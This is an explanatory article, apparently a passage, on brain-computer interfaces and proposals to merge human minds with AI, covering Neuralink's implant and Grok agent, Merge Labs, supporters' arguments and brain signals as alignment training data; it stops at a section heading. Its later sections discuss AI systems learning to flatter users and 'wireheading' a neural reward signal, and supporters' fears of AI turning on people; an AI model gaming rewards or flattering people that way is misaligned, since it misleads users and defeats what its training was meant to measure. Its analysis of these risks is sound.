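# Merging human minds with AI and sharing computing between them: is it safe or wise?

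## What merging with an AI or sharing computing with it would mean

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) dates the first recording of the brain's electrical activity to 1924 and the first scientific use of the term "brain-computer interface" to 1973. BCIs were laboratory equipment for most of the time since then, but today some people who cannot move or speak use implanted ones at home to write, talk and work.

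Some technologists want to go much further and link human brains to artificial intelligence so closely that person and machine would share the work of thinking, or become one mind. They argue that people could stay in charge of AI this way. Such a link is a long-term aim of Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, and of Merge Labs, a start-up that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded.

In shared computing, a person's brain does part of a mental task and an AI system does the rest, running on an implant, a nearby device or a remote server. Merging is a connection so close and lasting that the person and the AI act as one agent, or at least that people would describe them as thinking as one.

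Popular accounts often jump from existing devices to merging. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, profiled Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who can move a cursor with his mind. LIFE's editors introduced the story by asking whether he is a sign of a future in which humans and machines become one, and added that Musk thinks so. There are many possible arrangements between controlling a cursor and merging with a machine, and an argument about one may not apply to another.

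### How a brain-computer interface works

The process starts with a sensor that detects the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to one another. Electrodes on the scalp pick up only a blurred total from very many neurons, because skin, fat and bone lie in the way, so recording single neurons requires surgery. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* of April 2024 says the company's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 flexible threads, each thinner than a human hair. A surgical robot inserts the threads because they are too fine for human hands. Before the first operation on a person, in January 2024, doctors scanned the man's brain to find the patch of cortex that became active when he tried to move his hand, and aimed the threads there. Electronics inside the implant process the signals and send them wirelessly to an application on an external computer.

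That application contains the decoder, software that turns patterns of brain activity into an estimate of what the person intends. Engineers typically train a decoder by asking the user to attempt known movements or sentences and matching the recordings to them. Yehya, writing for the University of California, Davis, describes a man whose surgeon placed four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in a brain region that coordinates speech. The electrodes record his attempt to move the muscles of speech, and software translates the pattern into units of sound and then into words. Speech decoders usually also include a language model, which picks the most likely words when the sounds are uncertain. A little of the output therefore comes from the language model's predictions, even in a device that only reads brain activity.

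The same man has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he has used the implant daily for two years without researchers present, and has worked full time during that period. He is only one person, but this is good evidence that reading from the brain can be useful outside a laboratory. Decoders take work to keep accurate because the recorded signals change over time. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that pretraining on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings had kept decoders working for weeks without recalibration.

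The decoder's output then becomes a command: a cursor movement, a letter, a synthetic voice, or a sentence sent to another program. The user sees or hears the result and adjusts. This feedback matters because the user has to learn too. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Bradford Smith, the first Neuralink recipient with ALS, could barely hit a target at first and needed weeks of practice with imagined hand and jaw movements before he gained control. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, reports that users begin a session by trying to move a hand and stop thinking about the hand after some minutes.

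Delay also affects the feedback. The earlier system produced text, but Neurotech Reports describes a later UC Davis system that produces a voice as the person tries to speak, with no detectable lag. The participant could change his intonation and sing simple melodies with it.

Some devices add stimulation. Here the electrodes pass small currents into the tissue and so change how neurons fire.

### Read access and write access

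A system with read access can record and decode brain activity but cannot alter it. A system with write access can change brain activity directly, without going through the senses, for example by electrical stimulation. A film and the cursor on a Neuralink user's screen also change brain activity, but they do so through the senses, so the person can look away or disbelieve what they show.

The N1 reads from the brain. Neuralink describes its electrodes as recording neural activity and does not mention stimulation. But the company's stated goal is a "generalized input / output platform" for every aspect of the brain, and in 2021 its engineers described a 4 by 5 millimetre chip that can both record and stimulate through 1,024 electrodes. Neuralink is also planning Blindsight, an implant for people with impaired vision, which would have to stimulate the brain for them to see anything through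 it. In September 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Blindsight a "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up review but is not approval.

### A ladder of coupling

The arrangements that people discuss under the heading of merging can be put in a rough order, from loose to tight.

| Arrangement | What the brain does | What the AI does | Where the computing runs | Can the person disconnect? | Status in late 2026 |
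|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI through a screen | Forms the request, reads and judges the answer | Produces the answer | Usually remote servers | Yes, by closing the program | Everyday use |
| Read-only implant that commands an AI agent | Forms the request and attempts to say it | Decodes the request, plans and carries out the steps | Implant, nearby computer or phone, and usually remote servers for the agent | Yes from the agent; giving up the implant may mean giving up speech | Prototype |
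| Shared control | Supplies a direction or goal | Estimates the goal and adjusts the action | Mostly a nearby computer | Yes, if the design lets the user switch the help off | Laboratory experiments |
| Closed-loop stimulation | Produces the activity that triggers the device, and responds to the pulses | Detects a pattern and sets the stimulation | Mostly the implant | Often only with a clinician's help; the person does not approve each pulse | Medical use |
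| Exocortex | Does some of the remembering and reasoning | Does the rest, and returns results as brain activity | Remote servers, perhaps with local hardware | In principle, perhaps with a loss of abilities | Does not exist |
| Single merged mind | No clear division | No clear division | Brain and machines together | Unclear who would do the disconnecting | Does not exist |

The order follows how tightly the brain and the machine are joined, not how capable the AI is. A chatbot on a screen is far more capable than the software in a medical stimulator, but only the stimulator can directly change what neurons do. No publicly known device lets a general-purpose AI directly change activity in a human brain. Most hopes and most serious worries about merging concern that combination.

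### Neuralink's implant and the Grok agent

The nearest thing to an AI agent on a neural link is a prototype from October 2026. On 29 October, Neuralink posted about a 72-hour engineering sprint with a participant in VOICE, its study of restoring speech. The company's one-line summary of the post leaves out the AI agent, so the details here come from press accounts, the fullest of which is Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. The engineers worked in the man's home and prototyped eight features, including phone calls in a synthetic voice and a keyboard that takes dictation from the implant.

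One of the eight connects the implant to Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI. The participant thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task. The decoder turns the attempted speech into a request, and software passes it to a Grok agent, which carries out the task on the computer by itself. Neuralink presented this as a first illustration of what a faster connection between brain and machine would allow.

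The link transmits a sentence, and anyone who can type or speak could give the same agent the same instruction. Grok has no access to the man's thoughts beyond the words that the decoder produces. This is a large practical gain for someone who can neither type nor speak, but it is a small step towards shared thinking, because the person asks and the program acts, as with an ordinary computer assistant.

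Another of the eight features detects from the participant's brain activity when he is trying to speak and starts recording his speech automatically. Before, he needed a button to start and stop the recording. The change suits a man who is losing the use of his muscles, but it also means that a software estimate, rather than a deliberate act, determines when the machine records his words.

CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink has tried the new functions with one participant and has published no detailed figures for speed, accuracy or reliability with Grok. Nobody outside Neuralink can yet say how often the agent misunderstands a request, or how easily the user can stop it partway through. Neuralink's *VOICE* entry in a trial registry describes VOICE as an early feasibility study, a small first test of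 safety and function.

The implant is further along in development than the agent. Neuralink counted 21 recipients in January 2026. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes a statement of 25 November in which the company said it had "30+" recipients and that the FDA had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial called LINK. A pivotal trial is large and rigorous enough to support a later application to sell the device. Seven of the recipients are in Britain, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By early December, Neuralink's website was inviting people to enrol in the pivotal trial.

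Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that Neuralink's implant remains investigational despite having permission for a trial, and that even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market. The trial, LINK, will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices by thought and whether the system stays safe and reliable over time. The company has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

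### Shared control and closed-loop stimulation

In shared control, the user's decoded intention and an AI's own estimate of it jointly determine an action. For example, a paralysed woman may be steering a robotic arm towards a cup with a noisy decoded signal that drifts to the left. The AI uses a camera image of the table to estimate that she wants the cup, and bends the arm's path towards it. The resulting movement differs somewhat from both what her brain signal specified and what the AI would have done alone. Researchers have tried such systems with cursors and robotic arms.

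A looser form of shared control is already in daily use. Smith, the Neuralink recipient with ALS, has had Grok suggest replies in conversation and draft some of his posts on X. According to t3n, this speeds up his communication but also raises the question of who is speaking. It isn't shared control in the strict sense, because Smith can read a draft before he sends it. With the robotic arm, the user's and the AI's contributions mix several times a second, so the user can't review the AI's part beforehand.

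In a closed loop, a device reads brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response, without the person deciding each time. NeuroPace's RNS System, an epilepsy implant that the FDA approved in 2013, works this way. It monitors electrical activity near where a patient's seizures begin. When it detects a pattern that the doctor has programmed it to look for, it delivers a short burst of current to interrupt the seizure without asking the patient first, because that would take too long.

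Implants that read brain activity, compute a response and stimulate the brain in a continuous cycle are established medicine. But their software has one narrow job, uses settings chosen by a doctor, and doesn't carry out plans in the outside world. We can learn about the safety of surgery, electrodes and stimulation from these devices' record, but little about what would happen if a general-purpose AI chose the pulses.

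### The exocortex and the merged mind

An exocortex is a proposed external processor that the brain would use as if it were additional cortex. A traveller with one might look at a sign in Portuguese and know what it meant, without composing a question or reading an answer, because a data centre had translated it.

In a 2019 paper, Martins and colleagues proposed detailed hardware for connecting a human brain to the cloud. They started from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that tiny robots will link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to a synthetic one in the cloud. Their design uses three kinds of robot, each small enough to travel through the blood vessels, cross the barrier between the blood and the brain, and enter or settle beside individual cells. One kind would sit inside neurons, where the outgoing fibre begins. Another would sit inside glial cells, which support the neurons,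 and the third would sit beside synapses, the junctions through which neurons communicate. Together they would monitor about 86 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses and send the data to a supercomputer through a network of optical fibres inside the head. Martins and colleagues expect the robots to manipulate brain activity as well as record it. They hope that users would gain instant access to nearly all human knowledge and could experience episodes from the lives of other willing people.

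The proposal's data rate of 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second comes from an estimate of the brain's electrical traffic. About 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses handle about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ pulses per second, or roughly 18 per synapse, and each pulse carries roughly 13 bits. The fibre network would have a volume of 30 cubic centimetres (about 2% of the brain's) and a capacity of 10¹⁸ bits per second, well above the estimated data rate.

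These figures are very uncertain. Martins and colleagues themselves cite estimates of the brain's processing rate from about 10¹¹ to above 10²⁹ bits per second, depending on which parts of a cell one counts as processing information. Because the estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion billion, nobody knows how much data a full interface would have to carry. For comparison, the N1 has one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

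The more basic problem is that the robots do not exist. No one has built a machine that can steer through human blood vessels, enter a living neuron, stay there harmlessly for years and report what the cell does. The means of making them does not exist either. The paper relies on robots made of diamond-like material in a "nanofactory", and in 2019 the first such factory was still the goal of a research collaboration led by Robert Freitas, one of the paper's authors, and Ralph Merkle. The paper calls it conceivable that the interface could arrive within 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049. That estimate depends on inventing the factory, then the robots, and then showing that billions of them are safe in one head.

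Distance is another obstacle. According to the paper, a signal takes about 90 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back over the internet, whereas a neuron's pulse lasts about one millisecond. At that pace, a remote server could supply facts or slow calculations, but it could not take part in the rapid exchanges within the cortex. Even perfect hardware would not answer the hardest scientific question, which is what pattern of activity in this particular brain would amount to knowing what the sign means.

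A single merged mind would need all this, and the person and the AI would also have to become one agent, with parts in tissue and parts in machines. An exocortex, however closely integrated, is still a tool that a person uses. If a merged mind decided to move to another city, neither the brain nor the AI would have reached the decision alone, and it might make no sense to ask which of them wanted to go. No experiment with present implants gives evidence about whether such a mind is possible, or whether the original person would still exist after the merger.

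### Enhancement, merging and help with alignment

Today's implants restore abilities that illness or injury took away. Neuralink's mission statement lists this aim first, then adds a second, to "unlock human potential tomorrow". People who want to go beyond restoration have three different purposes, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

Enhancement makes people more capable, for instance by giving them a new sense or a better memory, but each person remains a separate agent. Merging aims to join the person and the AI. Its supporters hope that the joined pair would have no conflict of interest, or that the human part would keep a say in whatever the AI part does. Ambitious versions of both require write access to the brain, and better surgery and materials than anyone now has.

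The remaining purpose is to use brain data to help align AI, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, but a click on "good answer" conveys very little about why someone approved. Recordings of brain activity might convey more, though it is unclear how much they would add to a well-designed questionnaire. They would need read access only, and possibly no surgery, since a volunteer could wear removable sensors on the head for an hour. In a presentation to the German Ethics Council, Willett (2025) expected future decoders to draw on brain areas beyond the motor cortex and on more abstract representations of language, which would bring them nearer to the kind of data this proposal needs.

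Alignment differs from oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, judge, correct and stop what an AI system does. Suppose a man asks an agent, through his implant, to answer a letter from his landlord. The agent is aligned with him in this matter if it tries to write the reply he had in mind. He has oversight if he can follow what it is writing, notice a mistake and stop the letter from going out. He could have full oversight of an agent that keeps getting his wishes wrong, or none over one that happens to get them right.

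## The case for merging: people must keep pace with AI to stay in charge

Many supporters of merging start from a worry about AI. They expect AI systems to become far more capable than people, they doubt that anyone will prevent it, and they think that people who stand apart from such systems will lose their say in what happens. So they want people to join the systems. Set out in steps, the case is:

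1. AI will greatly surpass human abilities.
2. Nobody is going to stop this.
3. People who stay separate from such AI will lose control of their future.
4. People who join closely enough with it will share its abilities and still direct how they are used.
5. Engineers can build the necessary connection in time.

Conclusion: people should merge with AI, and should start soon.

Many critics of merging, like its supporters, expect AI to surpass people. The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen to people who stay separate and what merging would do for those who join. Supporters offer four independent arguments. Musk's is about bandwidth, and Altman's is about competition between species. D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, argues that merged partners share a fate. Several people argue that merging will happen whether or not anyone recommends it.

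### Bandwidth and the third layer

The fullest version of Musk's argument is in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay that the blogger Tim Urban published in 2017 after interviewing Musk. Musk divides the mind into two layers. The limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, produces hunger, fear and desire, while the cortex plans and reasons. Musk wants to add a digital "tertiary layer", an AI in the cloud connected to the brain so well that its answers would feel like the person's own ideas. People already experience the two biological layers as one self, which is why they say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry". Musk expects them to experience the AI as part of themselves too, so that an argument with it would feel like being in two minds.

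Musk thinks the obstacle is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between person and machine. Someone using a phone types with two thumbs, which is extremely slow by a computer's standards. At that speed, he says, the AI will carry on without us, and the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on us. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the person, so it would have no separate person to turn on. Musk counts among the good outcomes one in which people who do not merge might end up like house cats.

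He also has a political reason for merging. He fears that a small group will monopolise AI, as well as that AI will escape control. He hopes that billions of people with their own AI extensions would keep one another in check, so that no one could take over. But billions of people with equally good AI on their laptops would have the same balance of power, because it depends on how widely AI is shared.

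Musk says that the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which puts the human brain in the junior position. People use the cortex much of the time to work out how to satisfy limbic urges such as hunger. But they also use it to overrule their appetites, and some take drugs that suppress them. An AI in the same position would sometimes serve a person's wishes and sometimes override them, and if it had write access to the person's brain, it might change those wishes.

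Urban also raised the concern with Musk that even a very good interface would leave a vast gap between the speed of human thought and that of a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but said it was a move in the right direction. That is a much weaker claim than saying the AI would be you. A link could be a thousand times faster than typing with thumbs and still leave the person too slow to take part in most of what the AI does.

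### Competition between two species

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He preferred "one team" whose members all care about everyone's well-being, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

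Altman used the word "merge" very broadly, to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already started, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds affect how they feel. He admitted he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him towards. This is an odd example for a supporter to choose, because if the merge has already begun with software that steers its users, coming closer to AI doesn't by itself put people in charge of it.

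The argument also depends on AI systems wanting to be dominant, which Altman assumes, and on no separate AI remaining after the merge. The second assumption looks doubtful, because companies would still have reasons to run AI systems with no person attached. Merged people would then be competing with systems that aren't slowed down by a brain, and would win only if a person and an AI together performed better than the AI alone.

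Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks that a close link between people and AI could let an AI system use tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without being able to put it into words (*Humanity's Next Leap*, Hyperdimensional, early 2024). An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any monitor shows it. This is a good reason to expect useful partnerships, but they might not last, because a system that learns what the nurse knows through the link may be able to work without the nurse.

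### Shared fate: the comparison with mitochondria

In his TED talk *Why humans should merge with AI*, Phoenix (2026) said that people need to "eat the AI". The phrase refers to events about two billion years ago. According to Recall's automatic summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he described how photosynthesising bacteria released oxygen and caused a mass extinction, and how cells then merged and produced a new kind of life. Phoenix sees AI as a crisis on the same scale. He argues that AI will replace people if it stays separate, because it becomes smarter, faster and cheaper every week.

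Biologists broadly agree that a host cell, probably an archaeon, took in a bacterium that could use oxygen to get energy from food. Archaea are single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. The bacterium survived and multiplied inside the host, and passed into the daughter cells whenever the host divided. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in our cells and still carry a little DNA of their own. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted this merger among evolution's "major transitions", in which things that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

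Shared reproduction aligned the partners' interests. Once the bacterium could no longer leave, it had descendants only if its host did, and lines of bacteria that harmed their hosts tended to die out with them. Animals usually inherit mitochondria only from the mother, which also limits competition between different lines inside one cell. Some conflict remains. In many plants, certain mitochondrial genes block pollen production, because mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds and gain nothing from pollen. Other genes, in the nucleus, have evolved to restore pollen production.

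Nothing like this would link a person to an AI model. A company can run the same model for millions of customers, and the model carries on if one of them dies. Its developer decides whether it has a successor, mostly based on how well it performs and sells. Some supporters suggest building in the missing dependence, for example with AI that works well only with regular feedback from many people, or with rules that require a system to get approval from several others, under human supervision, before it moves money or fires weapons. These may be good ideas, but developers could apply them without linking AI to anyone's brain.

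The two mergers also differ in speed. Researchers disagree about how quickly the cellular partnership formed, but the two sides adapted to each other over an immense number of generations, while AI developers replace their models within months. Natural selection would take far longer than genetics, which Musk told Urban he had rejected in favor of brain interfaces because a human takes twenty years to become an adult and "we just don't have that amount of time".

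The absorbed partner also lost nearly all its independence, and a mitochondrion can't survive for long on its own. Free-living relatives of the original bacterium typically have thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has 37. The others disappeared or moved into the host's nucleus, which now supplies almost all the proteins a mitochondrion needs. The cell makes more mitochondria when it needs more energy and breaks down faulty ones.

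Absorbing AI would not guarantee that people stay in control, even though Phoenix's slogan casts them as the host. In the cell, control went to the side that held most of the genes, and so most of the instructions for making the next generation. In a merger with AI, the machine part would be much easier to copy and revise than the brain, so a person might end up closer to the mitochondrion, doing something useful inside a system that something else directs. The host changed too. Its descendants have membranes of the bacterial type and are a different kind of organism from the original archaeon.

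Nobody can also say how often mergers between cells succeed, because all known complex cells descend from one lineage in which the merger worked, and failed attempts left hardly any trace. Other bacteria moved into cells and became parasites. One group, *Rickettsia*, belongs to the same broad class as the ancestor of mitochondria and includes a species that causes typhus.

Phoenix accepts that mergers can fail. According to Recall, he compared the danger to cancer, in which a cell stops acting as part of the body, and said that people would have to remain united for the merger to succeed. The history of mitochondria shows that two very different living things can combine into something lasting and more capable, but it gives no reason to expect that both will keep some control.

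### Inevitability

Phoenix also told his audience that they would all eventually get a brain chip. In a Politico article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted, he predicts that people will see a colleague get one first, hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said. Bloomberg Law's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors also expect people to be willing, and "perhaps compelled," to augment their brains.

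Olson (2026) writes in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment their intelligence.

The argument is that each person gains by adopting the technology, whatever others do, and that it becomes a necessity once enough people have it. Email followed this pattern, and many office jobs are now hard to hold without it. But smartphones are cheap, and anyone can put one in a drawer. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI in clinical trials. Will Biederman, who developed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its first implants, told the site that nobody really wants a hole in their head.

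An implant would also have to offer more than a phone does. A lawyer who can type questions to an AI system already has most of what the system can offer her. A colleague with an implant might get the same answers a few seconds sooner, but would need brain surgery first. The pressure that Phoenix expects would be strong only if a direct link let people do things they can't do with a screen, such as learn a language in an afternoon, and no device does this.

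Even if the prediction is right, that is no reason to welcome the result. People who get an implant because refusing would put them at too great a disadvantage are not obviously in charge of anything, and the pressure on those who do refuse is one of the strongest objections to the project. Inevitability is a better argument for planning, which seems to be how Altman uses it. In 2017 he thought the merge "probably cannot be stopped", and that the open question was what a successful one would look like.

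### Speed, means and the role of the state

Supporters disagree about most practical questions, including timing. Musk has given the most specific timeline and shown the most urgency. In 2017 he expected healthy people to be able to use a brain interface in about eight to ten years, and he wanted it to arrive before AI became too powerful. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* said that year that this would not happen. The ten years end in 2027, and Neuralink is still testing its implant in people with serious medical conditions, so the article has been right so far. Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take 50 years for people to begin getting implants for reasons other than disability.

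Altman expects merging to be gradual, and TechRadar quotes a later post of his in which "the merge happens slowly". Ball thinks merging could become an urgent issue in a few years or in several decades.

Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a merger that multiplies human intelligence. His forecast of a link between the cortex and the cloud inspired the design by Martins and colleagues. His reasons for merging are more cheerful than Musk's. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, quotes him as saying that the whole point of humans is to "expand who we are". On this view, merging would be worthwhile even if AI posed no danger.

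Kurzweil wants brain interfaces that don't require surgery. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap, so that they can record from neurons or stimulate them. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes a statement in which he said the approach could take brain interfaces beyond "today's surgical constraints". Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

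Ball also expects most people to avoid surgery, but he has ordinary consumer products in mind. He notes that his earphones already edit what he hears by softening sudden noises. Sensors in such devices might one day pick up the brain's electrical signals through the skin, and AI is good at interpreting crude data. He says a better screen design might even be enough. He considers writing an earlier merger, because it let people record a thought and examine it, which made longer chains of reasoning possible.

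Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put more weight on keeping people involved in each decision. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that tools which need human input at every step leave less of the planning to AI. He doubted this would be enough for long, because someone would eventually build a superintelligent system that people using ordinary tools could not match. He therefore saw brain-computer interfaces as a natural next step. The alternative, a world government strong enough to stop every small group with a computer from building such a system, appealed to him even less.

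In 2017, at least, Altman was more willing than Ball to involve governments, and he ended his post that year with a call for worldwide coordination. Ball distrusts early regulation. He thinks that each person should decide how to merge, and that heavily regulated fields end up with the fewest options. For now he wants officials to gather knowledge instead of writing rules, though he supports stronger legal protection for data about what goes on in a person's mind.

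Ball is otherwise wary of government, but he makes a large exception for people who choose not to merge. He expects those who merge to outcompete them, "perhaps comically so", and he doubts that markets will protect anyone who opts out. In the long run, he writes, the state will probably have to. The conflict Altman hoped to avoid between people and AI could therefore reappear between people who merge and people who don't.

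### Merge Labs and its money

The largest recent investment in these ideas is in Merge Labs, which announced a $252 million seed round, its first major fundraising, in January 2026. OpenAI led the round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*, and other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who co-founded the games company Valve. OpenAI has not said how much it invested, but according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Simplify's *Merge Labs*, it invested the most and the deal valued the company at $850 million.

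Merge Labs grew out of Forest Neurotech, a non-profit research group. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Forest's device as an ultrasound system that records activity from a larger part of the brain than electrodes can. The ultrasound bounces off moving red blood cells to measure blood flow, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. Infobae reports that the Forest team, working with hospitals in Los Angeles, detected signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries. However, blood flow takes seconds to respond, so this method is slow at tracking thoughts. Merge Labs' hiring page describes another approach, connecting with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". The company has not said publicly what products it will sell.

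OpenAI's reasons for investing differ from the ones Altman gave in 2017. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI wrote that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. It expects brain interfaces to give anyone a natural way to use AI, and it will work with Merge Labs on AI models for research. The announcement argues for a better interface and makes no argument about rival species or keeping up with superhuman machines. Someone could accept its argument and still think merging is a bad idea.

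Altman runs OpenAI, which invested in Merge Labs, and he is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, a role that OpenAI says he holds "in a personal capacity". Reports conflict on whether he invested his own money. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report from August 2025 that he would not, while Infobae lists him as a participant in the round. OpenAI is also one of the companies building the kind of AI that merging is supposed to protect people from. These interests don't make his argument wrong, since he wrote it down years before Merge Labs existed, but they are a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the answer. They are also a reason to ask whose AI customers would be joined to, because OpenAI expects such interfaces to use AI "operating systems" that interpret what the user intends.

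The funding shows that serious investors think there may be a business in brain-computer interfaces. It pays for research on them, but a working interface would still leave the most important premise of the case for merging untested.

### The human part has to steer

The case for merging assumes that people who merge with AI will still direct what happens. Suppose a woman who runs a delivery company has merged with an AI system, and a competitor cuts its prices. Within a second, the merged pair redraws the routes, changes the contracts and dismisses forty drivers, and it feels to her like her own decision. She has kept pace with AI, but if she would have felt just as sure about the opposite plan had the AI part produced it, she was not in charge of the company.

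The case succeeds only if what she wants affects what the pair does. If she wants to keep the drivers, the pair has to look for a way to do so, even if the AI part has not suggested it. If she rejects a plan, the pair has to stop, even when the AI part predicts that she will regret it. She also has to be able to want things that the AI part did not put into her head, or her approval means very little. Critics reply that an AI system that met these conditions would already be aligned with her, so merging would not be what made it safe. Supporters need to explain how the link itself would help her direct the pair, and they can't do so by pointing to higher bandwidth or to the fact that all her competitors have merged too.

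## The case for a limited link: brain data and enhanced researchers as aids to AI safety

Some people who work on AI safety want to use closer links between brains and computers to help solve the alignment problem, without merging people with AI. Their proposals range from recording how people react to an AI's answers to giving researchers an exocortex.

### Brain signals as training data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares two chatbot answers and clicks on the better one. A separate model learns to predict these clicks, and developers adjust the chatbot until it produces answers that this model scores highly. The click doesn't show whether the person found the other answer false, rude or dull.

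By 2021 alignment researchers were discussing how brain recordings might supply information that a rater's click leaves out. A volunteer would wear sensors while reading the answers, a decoder would turn the recording into a score, and the developers would use that score in training alongside the volunteer's own rating. A decoder might also report several reactions at once, such as strong amusement mixed with slight disgust, while few people could rate themselves on fifteen such scales after every answer.

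The same researchers considered two more ambitious uses of brain recordings. Training a model to imitate people's brain activity as well as their sentences might teach it human ways of thinking. The recordings could also help researchers infer what people value, by ruling out some of the many explanations that fit their behaviour equally well.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, puts the general argument in notation. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, A(t) is what the person visibly does, including giving ratings, and B*(t) is the part of B(t) that a scanner or sensor captures. All voluntary actions start in the brain, so A(t) reflects only some of B(t). Brain data is worth collecting if B*(t) contains something useful that A(t) lacks. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, thinks it does, but his paper is theoretical.

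Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, tried a simple version with ten healthy volunteers. Each wore a cap with 64 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The volunteers looked at AI-generated images beside their text prompts and pressed a button to mark each image as satisfactory or not. The best decoder predicted their answers from the EEG about 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The team then used the decoder to steer an image generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, another AI model rewrote the prompt and the generator tried again. On average, the volunteers reported more satisfaction than with the baseline settings.

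The aim was to help people who cannot speak or type, and a signal that is right four times in five could be useful to them. The result is weak evidence that brain data would help with alignment. The decoder learned from button presses and can only predict them, so anyone who can press the button gives a better answer by doing so. The team also discarded trials in which a volunteer rated the same image differently on a second look, because mixed feelings produce a less distinct signal. A brain recording would add the most to a rating in those cases.

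### When the reaction and the judgement disagree

Suppose a woman asks an AI system about her plan to open a bakery. One answer warns her that the rent would use up her profits, and her brain activity shows displeasure. Another praises the plan, and she enjoys reading it. After thinking about both, she rates the warning much higher because it may keep her from losing her savings.

On a scale from 0 to 1, say that she rates the warning 0.9 and the praise 0.4, while the decoder scores her pleasure at 0.2 for the warning and 0.95 for the praise. The developers train on a weighted average of rating and pleasure, in which pleasure has weight *w*:

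- Warning: 0.9 × (1 − *w*) + 0.2 × *w*
- Praise: 0.4 × (1 − *w*) + 0.95 × *w*

The two totals are equal when *w* is 0.4. If the developers give her pleasure more weight than that, they train the system to flatter her.

The decoder correctly detected that she enjoyed the praise, but enjoying an answer is different from approving of it after thinking about what it is for. Her considered judgement also takes place in her brain, so a better decoder might detect it. But to train that decoder, engineers would have to know which recordings show considered judgement, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

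It would be safer to treat a disagreement as a reason to ask again. If she clicks "good" while the recording suggests confusion, the developers could show her the answer a second time. They would still go by her judgement, and use the recording only to choose which judgements to check. A follow-up question might do the same more cheaply.

AE Studio, a consulting company that put its profits into BCI research, has proposed "reinforcement learning from neural feedback". *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a critical response, calls this "a direct invitation for wireheading". Wireheading means driving up a reward signal without doing what the signal was supposed to measure. A system rewarded for activity in people's brains would learn to produce that activity, whether or not its answers were good. Chatbots trained on clicks can already learn to flatter users, and richer data from the brain could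 make them better at it.

### Enhanced researchers and the exocortex

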